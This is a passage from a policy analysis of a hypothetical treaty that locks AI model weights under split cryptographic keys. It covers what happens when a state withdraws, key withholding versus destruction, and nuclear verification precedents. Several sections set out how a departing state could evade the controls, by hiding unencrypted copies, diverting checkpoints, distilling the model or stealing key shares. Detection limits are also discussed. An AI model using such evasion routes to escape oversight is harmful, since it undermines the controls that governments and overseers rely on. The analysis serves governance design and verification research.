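The NPT's members had another chance to agree on consequences for withdrawal at their review conference in the spring of 2026. The United Nations (2026) expected the conference to consider "measures to address withdrawal", among other subjects. The Vienna Group of Ten, which now has eleven member states, had already raised the issue in a working paper, *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), whose title also includes "discouraging withdrawal". The group submitted another paper with the same title to the next preparatory meeting.

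The most specific proposals came from twelve states, including Germany, Japan and Canada, in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). They wanted nuclear material and facilities to stay under safeguards after a state withdrew. They also asked exporters to insist on a right of return, in almost the same words as resolution 1887. The right would cover the exported items and any "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, that the buyer had produced with them.

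The conference adopted none of this. It ended on 22 May without a consensus document, the third review conference in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five themes the UN lists from the last draft do not include withdrawal, although the draft may have mentioned it under another heading.

Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep language calling on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, and that Russia objected. The conference president cut the paragraph on North Korea from a draft he issued at midnight before the final day, along with other passages on which he thought the differences were too great to resolve. The main remaining dispute was between the United States and Iran over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. Elbahtimy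 (2026), who followed the last day in New York, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the president chose not to put the text to a decision, which spared any government from having to block it publicly.

NPT members still have no agreed rule on what a departing state must give up, more than two decades after North Korea left, and their next review conference is in 2031. One reason is that these conferences work by consensus, so a state that might want to leave can block any rule that would make leaving less attractive. The members of a treaty on model keys would do better to settle the question before the treaty takes effect, when none of them yet knows who will want to leave.

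### A's own model

The main weakness of the nuclear proposals as a guide to A's key is that they mostly concern equipment supplied by someone else. They fit well only if B trained the locked model and supplied it to A. In that case, B couldn't rely on A to return every copy, but the holders could make all of A's encrypted copies useless by never releasing the key. Similarly, Japan's 2005 proposal would have let suppliers require the "neutralization" of their exports instead of their return.

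The twelve states' rule about material produced with exported equipment also has a rough counterpart in AI. A might train B's model further, or use it to write training data for a new model. If A started from B's weights, an inspector who could compare the two sets of weights would probably see the resemblance. A new model trained only on the output of B's model contains none of B's weights, so B would have more trouble proving where it came from.

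If A trained the model itself, the post-2003 proposals give the other members much less support. Even the European Union's position, which covered home-built facilities, would have let the state keep running its own reactors under safeguards. By analogy, A would keep using its model within the treaty's limits, with the custodian still approving each use. Refusing A all access would be harsher than what the EU, Japan or the United States suggested in 2005 for anything home-made.

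B, C and D would have a better argument if A had trained the model while they held back their own work because of the treaty. Part of A's lead would then come from their restraint. But A presumably held back too, which benefited the others, and nobody could calculate the balance precisely. The argument seems to justify withholding the key only until the others have had time to catch up.

### Custody without A's cooperation

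The key shares take up almost no space. The main costs of keeping them are guarded buildings, staff, audits and new hardware every few years. If the four states had split the bill equally, each of the remaining three would pay a third instead of a quarter.

The holders' authority is a bigger problem, because even if Article 70 of the Vienna Convention lets them keep their shares, it doesn't cover what they may use them for. A no longer has a vote when the members change the custodian's rules, appoint its director or move its shares to another country. The treaty would need to fix the permitted uses in advance, for example by allowing release only if A rejoined or a named court ordered it. It would also need to name a successor for the treaty office's share, because the treaty might not last. If C left next, the custodian would consist of two states and an office, and if they quarrelled, there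 might be nobody left to return A's key or withhold it.

Without inspectors, the holders also wouldn't know whether A still needed their key. A could have broken into its chips and extracted the model a month after leaving. B, C and D might then spend years offering A the key while A pretended to need it.

If A does need the key, the holders can use it to bargain. They could offer renewed access in exchange for inspections, a limit on A's next training run or a return to the treaty. They might also be tempted to demand trade concessions or a change in A's foreign policy, which would confirm any fears governments had about joining. The offer loses value as A trains new models or buys access to someone else's.

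The three states can't be sure of bargaining as a group, either. A could make a private deal with B and C and ignore D. D might learn of this only when A's model started running.

A could also try to steal the shares. Suppose its spies have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing any given holder's share, and that one theft doesn't affect the chance of another. A needs two of the other four shares. Over ten years, the chance that it gets them is

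1 − 0.98⁴⁰ − 4(1 − 0.98¹⁰)(0.98³⁰) ≈ 0.155

or about 15.5 percent. If the holders refresh their shares annually, A's own share stops working and its spies need three new ones from the same year. The ten-year chance falls to about 1 in 3,200. The 2 percent is invented, and the thefts might not be independent, since a flaw in one brand of secure hardware could expose several holders at once. But the comparison shows that a custodian that merely locked its shares in a safe and forgot about them would be taking a considerable risk.

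A withheld key also poses a risk to A, because B, C and D have enough shares to use it. If their spies copied the encrypted file from A's data centre, they could run A's model. A can protect itself by encrypting the weights with its own key before applying the treaty's lock. Running the model would then require both keys, so A still could not bypass the custodian, and the other members could not use the custodian to steal A's model.

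### Erasing a model by erasing its key

Destroying the key would remove both the bargaining chip and the target. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure. An office disposing of an encrypted disk can erase the key instead of overwriting all the data, which stays on the disk but becomes unreadable. For A's model, this means destroying 32 bytes instead of two terabytes, and it works even on copies that nobody can find.

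*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current American guidance on disposing of stored data and replaced a 2014 version. It leaves the details of most other methods to outside standards but treats cryptographic erasure more fully, because people use it on every kind of encrypted storage. According to NIST, the new text covers more types of key, explains how to erase keys using an international standard, and clarifies when an organisation may rely on cryptographic erasure if someone else manages the keys.

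A treaty key is managed outside the device by design, so erasing the device's copy leaves the other copies intact. The guidance also addresses how far an organisation can trust a manufacturer's claim that its product erases data. This would matter to the custodian too, since its key shares would sit in commercial hardware.

In NIST's usual case, however, the organisation that owns the disk wants the data gone, whereas A owns the disks and wants to keep the data. A would have preserved the encrypted file, any recorded messages and perhaps some chips, in the hope that someone would make a mistake. A NIST draft of July 2025 describes sanitized data as infeasible to reach "for a given level of effort", and a government that may spend years trying can apply close to the highest level of effort.

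Splitting the key into shares changes who can destroy it. A keeps its share, so the other holders must destroy enough of theirs that the remaining shares, including A's, fall below the threshold needed to reconstruct the key.

| Shares needed to use the key (of five) | Holders A must win over to use it | Holders other than A who must destroy their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
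| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

With a threshold of three, B, C and the treaty office could destroy the key even if D refused to take part. If two of these four secretly kept their shares, the key would survive. Raising the threshold makes the key harder to steal and easier to destroy, but also easier to lose. With a threshold of five, losing a single share in a vault fire would make the model permanently unreadable.

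### Proving that the key is gone

Suppose the members invite A and the press to watch. Officials carry four tamper-resistant devices into a room, check the serial numbers and seals, and feed the devices into a furnace. The witnesses can be confident that those devices no longer exist, but they can't tell whether someone copied a key share out of one of them the year before.

Even with better cameras, witnesses at any ceremony to destroy a key share could not tell whether the holder had kept a copy. When a government cuts up a missile, inspectors who know how many it had can count the rest. Copying a share, like copying model weights, leaves the original in place, so counting does not reveal the copy. A dishonest holder who has a copy can still hand over the real device, answer every question and pass every test, just as an honest holder would.

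Cryptographers have designed encryption that would, in theory, let someone prove that they deleted a message. It relies on quantum states, which cannot be copied perfectly. Using it here would require storing those states reliably for years, which is far beyond present technology. Ordinary keys don't allow such a proof.

The members can make a hidden copy less likely if they prepare before the key exists. They could jointly generate shares of the key inside devices built never to export them, so that nobody sees a share or holds the whole key. Experts from rival states could examine the design and choose devices at random to take apart. Melting the devices in a furnace would then destroy the only copies that were supposed to exist. The members would still have to trust the devices and the record of how they had been handled.

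They would also have to account for copies outside the vaults. If A's engineers created the key before splitting it, A may have kept a copy. The chips that ran the model received some form of the key, and A's network may have recorded the encrypted messages that carried it. Sets of shares from before each refresh would also have to be destroyed.

This affects A's behaviour as well as the members' confidence. If A doesn't believe the ceremony destroyed the shares, it will keep looking for them and may suspect that B kept the key for its own use. The holders could then have given up their bargaining chip without ending A's search.

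### The file decades later

A can store the encrypted model almost for free and wait. If the holders really have destroyed the key, A would need another way to read the file. Guessing the key would remain hopeless even with a large quantum computer. The best known quantum search would cut the number of steps for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸, which would still take roughly ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

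A mathematical flaw in the cipher could make the search much shorter. Analysts have studied the leading ciphers for decades without finding such a flaw, but nobody has proved that none exists. A mistake in generating the key is probably a more realistic danger. If a faulty random number generator could produce only a trillion different keys, a computer testing a million a second could try them all in under 12 days.

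The messages that delivered the key to A's chips may be the weakest point. Many systems still protect such messages with older forms of public-key encryption, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. If A recorded the messages, it could decrypt them once it had such a computer, and destroying the shares would not have kept the key from A. NIST published standards for public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers in 2024, so a treaty written now could require them from the start, though this would not protect messages A had already recorded.

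A model recovered after thirty years would probably be far behind the best systems of the time, so A would gain little advantage over its rivals. This is less reassuring if the members locked the model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, since it could still do so unless defences had improved.

### Choosing between the two

Withholding the key lets the holders release it later if they learn, for example, that B had been cheating all along, as A claimed when it left. If they have destroyed the key, they can only apologise and pay compensation. But withholding relies on every future government in B, C and D to behave well, while destruction requires the holders to do so only once.

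Whether the custodian withholds or destroys the key, A loses less than the model's full value, because it still has the engineers, training data and code to train a replacement. Suppose having the model is worth $200 billion more to A than starting again. Destruction makes that $200 billion loss certain. If the key is withheld and A thinks it has an even chance of getting it back soon, its expected loss is about $100 billion. But A might still prefer destruction if its greatest fear was B running the model against it, particularly if A had not added a lock of its own.

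A model that belongs to several members is harder to handle. Suppose A and B trained a model together and each has a copy encrypted with the same key. If A leaves, the custodian could withhold approval from A's chips and continue to approve B's, but destroying the key would take the model from B as well. To avoid this, B would first have to decrypt its copy under supervision and encrypt it again with a new key, with no share going to A. The holders could then destroy the old key. B would still have a working model while A had only an unreadable file, so A would have a good claim to be paid for its part of the training.

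Withholding the key gives A a reason to rejoin, because membership would restore its access immediately. If the custodian destroyed the key, the treaty could offer A only what it offers any new member. By the time A considered rejoining, it would also have trained new models outside the custodian's control, and it would have to place them under that control to return. Governments left North Korea's status open partly to make its return easier, and they might be reluctant to destroy a key for the same reason.

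The holders might also be reluctant because the threat of destruction gives them influence over A only until they carry it out. They could always argue for waiting a little longer, so they might end up withholding the key by default even if the treaty prescribed destruction. The members could program the devices to erase their shares on a fixed date, such as two years after A's exit, unless three holders voted to extend it. The delay would leave time to correct a mistake or negotiate a return. Automatic erasure would make the threat believable, but a missed vote or a software error could destroy a model that nobody wanted to lose.

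A government deciding whether to join would probably object to any form of key destruction. Other members could permanently destroy one of its most valuable assets if it left, and it might need to leave for reasons it can't foresee. Some states would refuse to join. Others might join but leave their best model out, which would be worse for the remaining members than a treaty with a milder rule.

One reply is that the other members could keep a backup. When A joined, it would make a second copy of the model, encrypted with a different key, and store it in D without keeping a copy of that file. If A left, the holders would destroy the key to the file on A's own disks. A would lose access to the model while it was outside the treaty, but the holders could restore it from the copy in D if A came back.

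For the other members, this has an advantage over simply withholding the key. If the key were only withheld, A's spies would need to steal just two shares of it, which would fit in a text message. Here they would have to steal both the backup key and the two-terabyte file. Sending the file over a 100-megabit connection takes about 44 hours, so D's guards would have a fair chance of noticing.

A would worry that the others could run the backup themselves. A could again encrypt the weights with its own key first, so that the file in D was useless without A's cooperation. The custodian couldn't then check that the file contained the model, but A would have little reason to cheat, since the backup would be there to protect A. D could still destroy the file or refuse to give it back, so A might want a second copy in a neutral country.

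The backup works only if the members are willing to let A have the model again someday. If they locked the model because they thought it too dangerous for anyone to run, they would want no copy to survive. They would then have to ask A to join knowing that it would permanently lose the model if it left.

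## The incentive to keep a secret unencrypted copy

The choice between returning, withholding and destroying the key matters only if A has no other way to read the model. If A hid an unencrypted copy before it left, it can ignore the custodian's decision. Custody can't rule out a hidden copy. The holders can test that their shares open the file on A's disks and that the file contains the right model, but the result would be the same if A had other copies elsewhere.

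### Where a copy could come from

A state can most easily make a secret copy of its model before the official copy is encrypted. Suppose A trained its model two years before joining the treaty. By then the unencrypted model has been on the servers that answer users' requests, on backup disks and on the machines where engineers test changes. A can encrypt the official copy and delete the others in front of inspectors, but the inspectors see only the copies A shows them. A can also encrypt its secret copy with its own key, which makes the file look like random data. An inspector who finds the disk then can't tell the file from an encrypted archive of tax records.

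A model trained after the treaty begins could still leak during training. Training programs regularly save copies of the weights to disk, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy months of work. If a run lasts 100 days and A diverts the checkpoint from day 95, it has a model with 95 percent of the training. This may be nearly as good as the final version, although developers usually add a last stage of training that makes a model more useful, and A would have to repeat that stage itself. An inspector who saw only the finished model wouldn't know how many checkpoints there had been or where they had gone.

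A could also use distillation, which doesn't require copying the weights. Engineers collect a large model's answers to many questions and train a smaller model to imitate them. A would need only the approvals it already gets for ordinary use. Ten million answers of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) come to roughly 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth the size of the weights file. Training an existing model with 70 billion weights on those answers would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Sixteen H100 chips could do this in about eight days. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, A could own that many chips outside monitored facilities, and training runs below 10²² operations would need no approval or monitoring.

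The smaller model would usually be worse than the original, particularly at difficult tasks, so it is only a partial substitute. The custodian could limit how many answers A collects. But a widely used model may give ten million answers a day, so a limit low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent much legitimate use.

### When a copy pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the rule for the keys affects A's decision. A keeps a copy if

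u + wV > dP

Here u is the value to A of using the copy covertly while A is still a member, and w is the chance that A will someday want to leave. V is the value of having the model as soon as A leaves, compared with what A would have under the treaty's rule. The chance that the other members detect the copy is d, and P is the penalty they would then impose. The values u, V and P are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

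Suppose A wants the copy only as insurance and would never run it while a member, so u = 0. Let w = 0.2, d = 0.1 and P = 150. The expected penalty is then 15 whatever happens to the keys. If the holders destroy the key on exit, a copy saves A from training a replacement, so V is high, say 100. If they return the key after the notice period, a copy saves A only the wait, so V might be 40. The middle row of the table assumes the holders withhold the key and A has an even chance of getting it back after the same wait.

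| Rule for the key | V | Expected gain (wV) | Expected penalty (dP) | Does a copy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed on exit | 100 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Withheld, with an even chance of return | 70 | 14 | 15 | No, but only just |
| Returned after notice | 40 | 8 | 15 | No |

Destroying the key makes exit slowest for a state that has no unencrypted copy of its model, but it also gives every state the strongest reason to make one. A state that responds by hiding a copy can run the model on the day it leaves the treaty, even though the rule was meant to make it start again from nothing.

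Returning the keys does not always remove the incentive to keep a copy. If covert use is worth more than 7 to A, then u + wV exceeds 15 and A gains from keeping a copy. A also gains if the chance of detection falls below about 5.3 percent, even with no covert use. If the keys are destroyed, the members would need a detection chance above 13.3 percent, or a penalty above 200, to make A better off without a copy.

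The model treats u and d as separate, but running a copy takes chips and people, which makes detection more likely. If covert use doubled d to 0.2, the expected penalty would be 30, and with returned keys the use would have to be worth more than 22 to A. An unused copy is the hardest kind to find, so a cautious government might leave its copy on a disk and not run it until it left the treaty.

The timing also favours making a copy. A would make it around the time it joined, when copying was easy and A could only guess whether it would ever want to leave. It could delete the copy later, but might be unable to make one once the lock was in place. However, the copy would lose value if A trained better models under the lock. To stay up to date, A would have to smuggle out a copy of each new model, and each attempt would give the other members another chance to catch it.

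### Checking completeness in South Africa and Iraq

The custodian would have to judge whether A had declared all its copies. Nuclear inspectors have had to make similar judgements, including about North Korea's 1992 declaration.

South Africa was a fairly easy case because its government cooperated. It had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, taken them apart in secret, and joined the NPT in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the declaration did not mention the weapons programme. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa did not have to declare what the material had been for.

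To check that the list was complete, the inspectors calculated a balance for each of the country's two enrichment plants. The uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, entering a plant should equal the amount leaving in the enriched product and the depleted waste, apart from small losses. Hiding some of the product should therefore have left a gap. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent gaps at both plants. The first plant's managers had thought the depleted uranium nearly worthless and had not measured it systematically, so the gaps weren't necessarily signs of cheating. The inspectors also compared that plant's declared production with its operating records, including its electricity use since 1980. Agreements of this kind require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

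The same team visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had dug two shafts in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests. The team reported a metal building, a concrete ramp and no evidence of nuclear testing. That finding was correct, because South Africa had abandoned the site without using the shafts, but the team's report did not mention the shafts.

In March 1993 President de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. His government had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before. By that September the inspectors had made 22 missions to the country and examined many thousands of operating records from the first plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what that plant could have produced. Its conclusions about natural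 and depleted uranium were less certain, because South Africa had kept no records of how much it used in experimental devices.

According to Kelley, the IAEA finished checking South Africa's original list by 1995. It did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010, almost two decades after it received the list. South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still question how much highly enriched uranium the country made and whether it disclosed all the foreign help it received. The inspectors could not have settled the second question, because South Africa had let them see the weapons programme on condition that they did not investigate its suppliers.

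Iraq's government was much less helpful. It had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on the facilities that states declared, had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and speak to anyone. Kelley thinks that even with these powers, the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants by itself. It needed satellite images and American specialists in electromagnetic enrichment, one of the methods Iraq was using.

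Iraq began to cooperate in 1995. By early 2003, according to Kelley, the inspectors had thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme left. The United States still kept pressing them to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues". Informants had claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards, and there were persistent reports of weapons factories under Saddam Hussein's palaces. Inspectors found none in 1998, and neither did the thousands of troops who lived in the palaces after the 2003 invasion. Kelley had an interest in defending his own team's work, but evidence from the occupation supported his account.

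Iraq's experience suggests that the payoff model should include the chance, f, that the other members punish a state for a copy it doesn't have. An honest A already expects to lose fP, so hiding a copy raises its expected loss by only (d − f)P. If f is 0.05, this increase falls from 15 to 7.5. A copy is worth 8 to A when keys are returned, so A would now keep one. False accusations would therefore weaken the treaty even if the members never missed a real copy.

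### Why a file is harder to find

Inspectors would have much less evidence to work with for model weights than they had for uranium, because copying a file uses up nothing they could weigh. Enriching uranium took years and a great deal of electricity, whereas copying two terabytes takes a few hours at most and uses about as much power as a desktop computer. Handling uranium also spreads particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, while an engineer who carries a disk out of a building leaves no comparable trace. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives and traced it to contamination from a workshop.

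The uranium balance has a partial equivalent for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors compare the total work that a data centre's chips could have done with the work its owner declared. This could reveal a large secret training run, which would occupy thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could learn how many large models A had trained, but not how many copies A had made of each.

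The records from before the lock would therefore be especially valuable. Kelley's first lesson from his inspections is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. Treaty negotiators could easily make this mistake by requiring A to erase all its old copies before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would learn more if A first had to preserve its backup catalogues, its disk purchase records and the logs showing who had opened the weights file. A could forge these records, but it would have to make thousands of entries agree across different systems. The South African plant records were useful for much the same reason.

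### Detecting or deterring a copy

For new models, the most direct remedy is to apply the lock from the first day of training, as in the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. A stolen checkpoint would then be as useless without the key as the finished file. This can't protect existing models, and it doesn't prevent distillation, because the model's answers have to leave the chips to be used.

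Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the most promising way to know about every running copy of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely monitored data centres. Security there would have to stop insiders as well as outside thieves. In A's case, the insiders would include the staff of A's own data centre, acting on their government's orders. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that countries might have to work on the security together.

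Baker and colleagues suggest that chips with the right security features, or network taps that read the data passing between chips, might allow inspectors to confirm that a model had stayed on approved hardware. They expect that a determined state could get around both until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps could also make key custody less secure, because a tap can check data only if the data is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key, which could create another place from which to steal a key.

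Inspectors could instead question the people who worked on the model. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They recommend neutral places for the interviews, asylum for people who report violations, and reporting channels that a surveillance state can't easily monitor. Baker and colleagues would add financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that no one would stand out by asking to talk privately.

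These methods depend on how many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. But diverting a checkpoint might take only five people, which would lower the chance to 4.9 percent. In the payoff model, that is low enough for a state to gain from keeping a copy even if the custodian returns the keys.

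If rewards and protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 3 percent, five people would give a 14 percent chance of detection, enough to deter A from keeping a copy even under the rule that destroys the keys. But A would choose the five people least likely to talk, and would probably watch them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblowers unlikely to be robust when only a few people run a copy of a model. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

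The members could also make it easier for A itself to confess. A later government might regret the copy but keep it because admitting to it would bring the penalty. South Africa voluntarily disclosed the history of its nuclear weapons program, and other states treated it leniently. It even kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, under IAEA inspection. A treaty could similarly waive the penalty for a state that reported its own copy and let inspectors trace how it was made. The waiver would have to end once an investigation began. Otherwise, A could keep its copy until it was about to be caught.

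National intelligence agencies may have the best chance of finding a copy that nobody reports. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. An agency might intercept a message about the copy or recruit one of the people who made it. If A used the copy widely, outsiders might notice the effects on A's economy. But Scher and Thiergart caution that two valuable uses, AI research and hacking, would be harder to spot.

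A copy is useless without chips to run it, so the members could look for chips instead. The plan by Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, intelligence and short-notice inspections to find them. The trillion-weight model is too big for the 16 H100s that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, but it would fit in the memory of 25. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 25 would be about one in every 60,000 to 80,000 shipped that year. The distilled model with 70 billion weights would fit on two H100s. Scher and Thiergart judge that restricting chips would be very difficult but possible if a model needs more than about 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware.

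The stronger claims in this work are not about hidden copies. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually verify rules on AI development and use involving thousands of chips over several months. They say their methods may not cover smaller uses, and their paper is a working draft that had not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today. That could be true even if several members had an old model on a hidden disk, because the agreement mainly restricts training new models.

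Chip monitoring would also weaken only part of A's incentive, by making covert use riskier and less valuable while A was a member. A could still load its copy onto its own data centre's chips as soon as the inspectors left. The copy would lose its value as insurance only if A had to give up those chips before leaving, as MIRI's Article XV would require.

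## How long the lock delays a departing state

A secret copy would give A a restricted model almost at once, but a state without one still has ways to get such a model. Nuclear policy has a term for how soon a state could do what a treaty forbids, which is its breakout time. For a key treaty, breakout time is the time A needs to get a restricted model running, counted from the day it decides to leave or cheat. A can use a secret copy, obtain the key to the locked file, train an equivalent model, or acquire one from someone else. It will presumably take the fastest route, so

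breakout time = min(T_copy, T_key, T_train, T_acquire)

The lock lengthens only T_key. If A needed ten years to extract the key but only five months to train a replacement, its breakout time would be five months, and a lock that held for twenty years would not increase it. Other measures have to slow the other routes. Inspections and whistleblowers make a secret copy riskier, limits on chips slow down training, and good security at other developers makes their models harder to steal.

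A may decide to leave long before it gives notice. While still a member, it could lawfully collect data, hire engineers and write the code for a training run it planned to start after leaving. B, C and D would see only the notice, so they would have less time to react than A's breakout time suggests.

The other states also wouldn't know which route A was taking. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that A has a secret copy it could run within a day, and that otherwise it would need 145 days to train a replacement. The average is about 116 days, which matches neither route. If the other states planned for the average, they would have a 20 percent chance of being nearly four months late.

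### Training a replacement

Researchers have no good estimate of how long a state would take to rebuild a model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 open research questions. One is how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. The training run itself is easier to estimate, because its length depends mainly on arithmetic:

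training time = operations ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose A's locked model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and A still has 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100 in a number format that developers often use for training. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so A gets only 40 percent of that speed. Repeating the training would take A 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

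Developers rarely publish how many operations their largest models took to train, so the first number is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Many useful models took far fewer. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On the same 100,000 chips, A could repeat a run the size of R1's in about 28 hours. A lock on a model of that size would therefore delay A very little unless A also lost most of its chips.

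The delay also shrinks over time, because developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation. Finke expects this to continue under a treaty that limits only the computing power used for training, since better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. Two years after A trained its model, an equivalent would need a ninth as many operations, and A could train it in about 16 days.

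A threefold yearly gain is near the middle of a wide range of estimates. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. They studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and measured how well each predicted text. The result may not apply to newer models, which get much of their skill from later stages of training.

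A would take much longer with fewer chips. If the members removed A's large clusters before it left, as MIRI's Article XV would require, A might still have some hidden chips. The table compares A's 100,000 chips with a hidden stock of 5,000, equal to about one in every 300 to 400 of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

| Progress since A trained the model | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
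|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 7.9 years |
| Two years at 1.8 times a year | 45 days | 2.4 years |
| Two years at 3 times a year | 16 days | 321 days |
| Two years at 5.3 times a year | 5 days | 103 days |

If training efficiency kept tripling every year, A could wait two years, train for 321 days and finish about 2.9 years after leaving. If it started at once and never updated its method, it would take 7.9 years.

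Removing chips delays retraining far more than any lock on the weights. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Repeating the original training run on those chips would take about 2,500 years. If efficiency tripled each year for two years, it would still take about 275.

These figures are illustrative and leave out most of the work of building a model. A would need training data, experienced staff and the practical knowledge that engineers gain by running large clusters. Engineers usually run many smaller experiments before a big run, and A's first attempt might fail. A might also need to build and power a data centre for its hidden chips. Five thousand H100s draw about 3.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

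These omissions matter less for A than for a country that has never trained a large model. A would probably still have the data, the code and many of the original staff. It would already know which methods had worked, so it could skip much of the experimenting. If A had put its best model into custody years before, its staff might also have thought of improvements they never had a chance to try.

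The treaty would also affect how quickly training became cheaper. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs, partly because cheaper training would undermine the limits on size. If this worked, A would stay closer to the top row of the table. But methods already published would still be known, and a few people working on algorithms would be harder to detect than a large training run.

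### Getting a model from elsewhere

A might not need to train a replacement. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and A can run these open-weight models on its own chips without anyone's approval. If an open-weight model performed as well as the locked one, A could have it working within days of leaving.

The gap between leading countries gives a rough idea of how long A would have to wait. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so the best open-weight models may also trail the best closed ones by about seven months. The open-weight lag could easily be longer if a Chinese company kept its best model to itself, or shorter if an American company published a strong one.

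With a seven-month lag between the best models and their open-weight equivalents, the lock quickly loses much of its value. Suppose A's model was the best in the world when A finished it. If A left three months later, it would have to wait about four months for an open-weight equivalent. If A left a year after finishing the model, an equivalent would already have been available for five months, and A would have little reason to want the key.

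This comparison treats capability as a single quantity, but two models can perform equally well overall and differ greatly at particular tasks. Suppose the members locked A's model because it could help design biological weapons. A later open-weight model might be just as good at programming and much worse at biology, especially if its developer had removed the relevant material from the training data. The lock could then keep protecting the members for years.

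The lag also depends on who has joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A would therefore wait much longer for an outside model if both leading countries were members and neither let its companies publish new weights. If one leading country stayed out, A might wait only months.

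A could also get a model privately. An ally outside the treaty could send A the weights of its own model over a fast connection in an afternoon, and A's spies might steal weights from a company with poor security. Renting access to a foreign company's model would be simpler, but the company's government could cut off that access, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. A state that had just left a treaty to escape outside control would probably want its own copy.

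### Ukraine's warheads and Moscow's codes

If A has no secret copy, few chips and no supplier, its breakout time depends on how quickly it can get the key. The closest historical case is Ukraine between 1991 and 1994, which had nuclear weapons on its soil while Moscow held the launch codes. Unlike A, Ukraine was not leaving a treaty. The weapons were already there when it became independent in the breakup of the Soviet Union.

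*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) describes the arsenal in Ukraine as the third largest in the world. It had 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons. The shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia by June 1992, so the later dispute was about the long-range missiles and the bombers' cruise missiles.

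The Soviet system for authorising a launch resembled a split key that works only when every share is present. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), the president and the defence minister each sent part of a permission code, and electronic devices combined these with a third part from the chief of the general staff. Missile crews needed further codes to unblock the missiles, and three wrong entries locked the crew out. If a crew tried to launch without authority, the system automatically alerted a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles.

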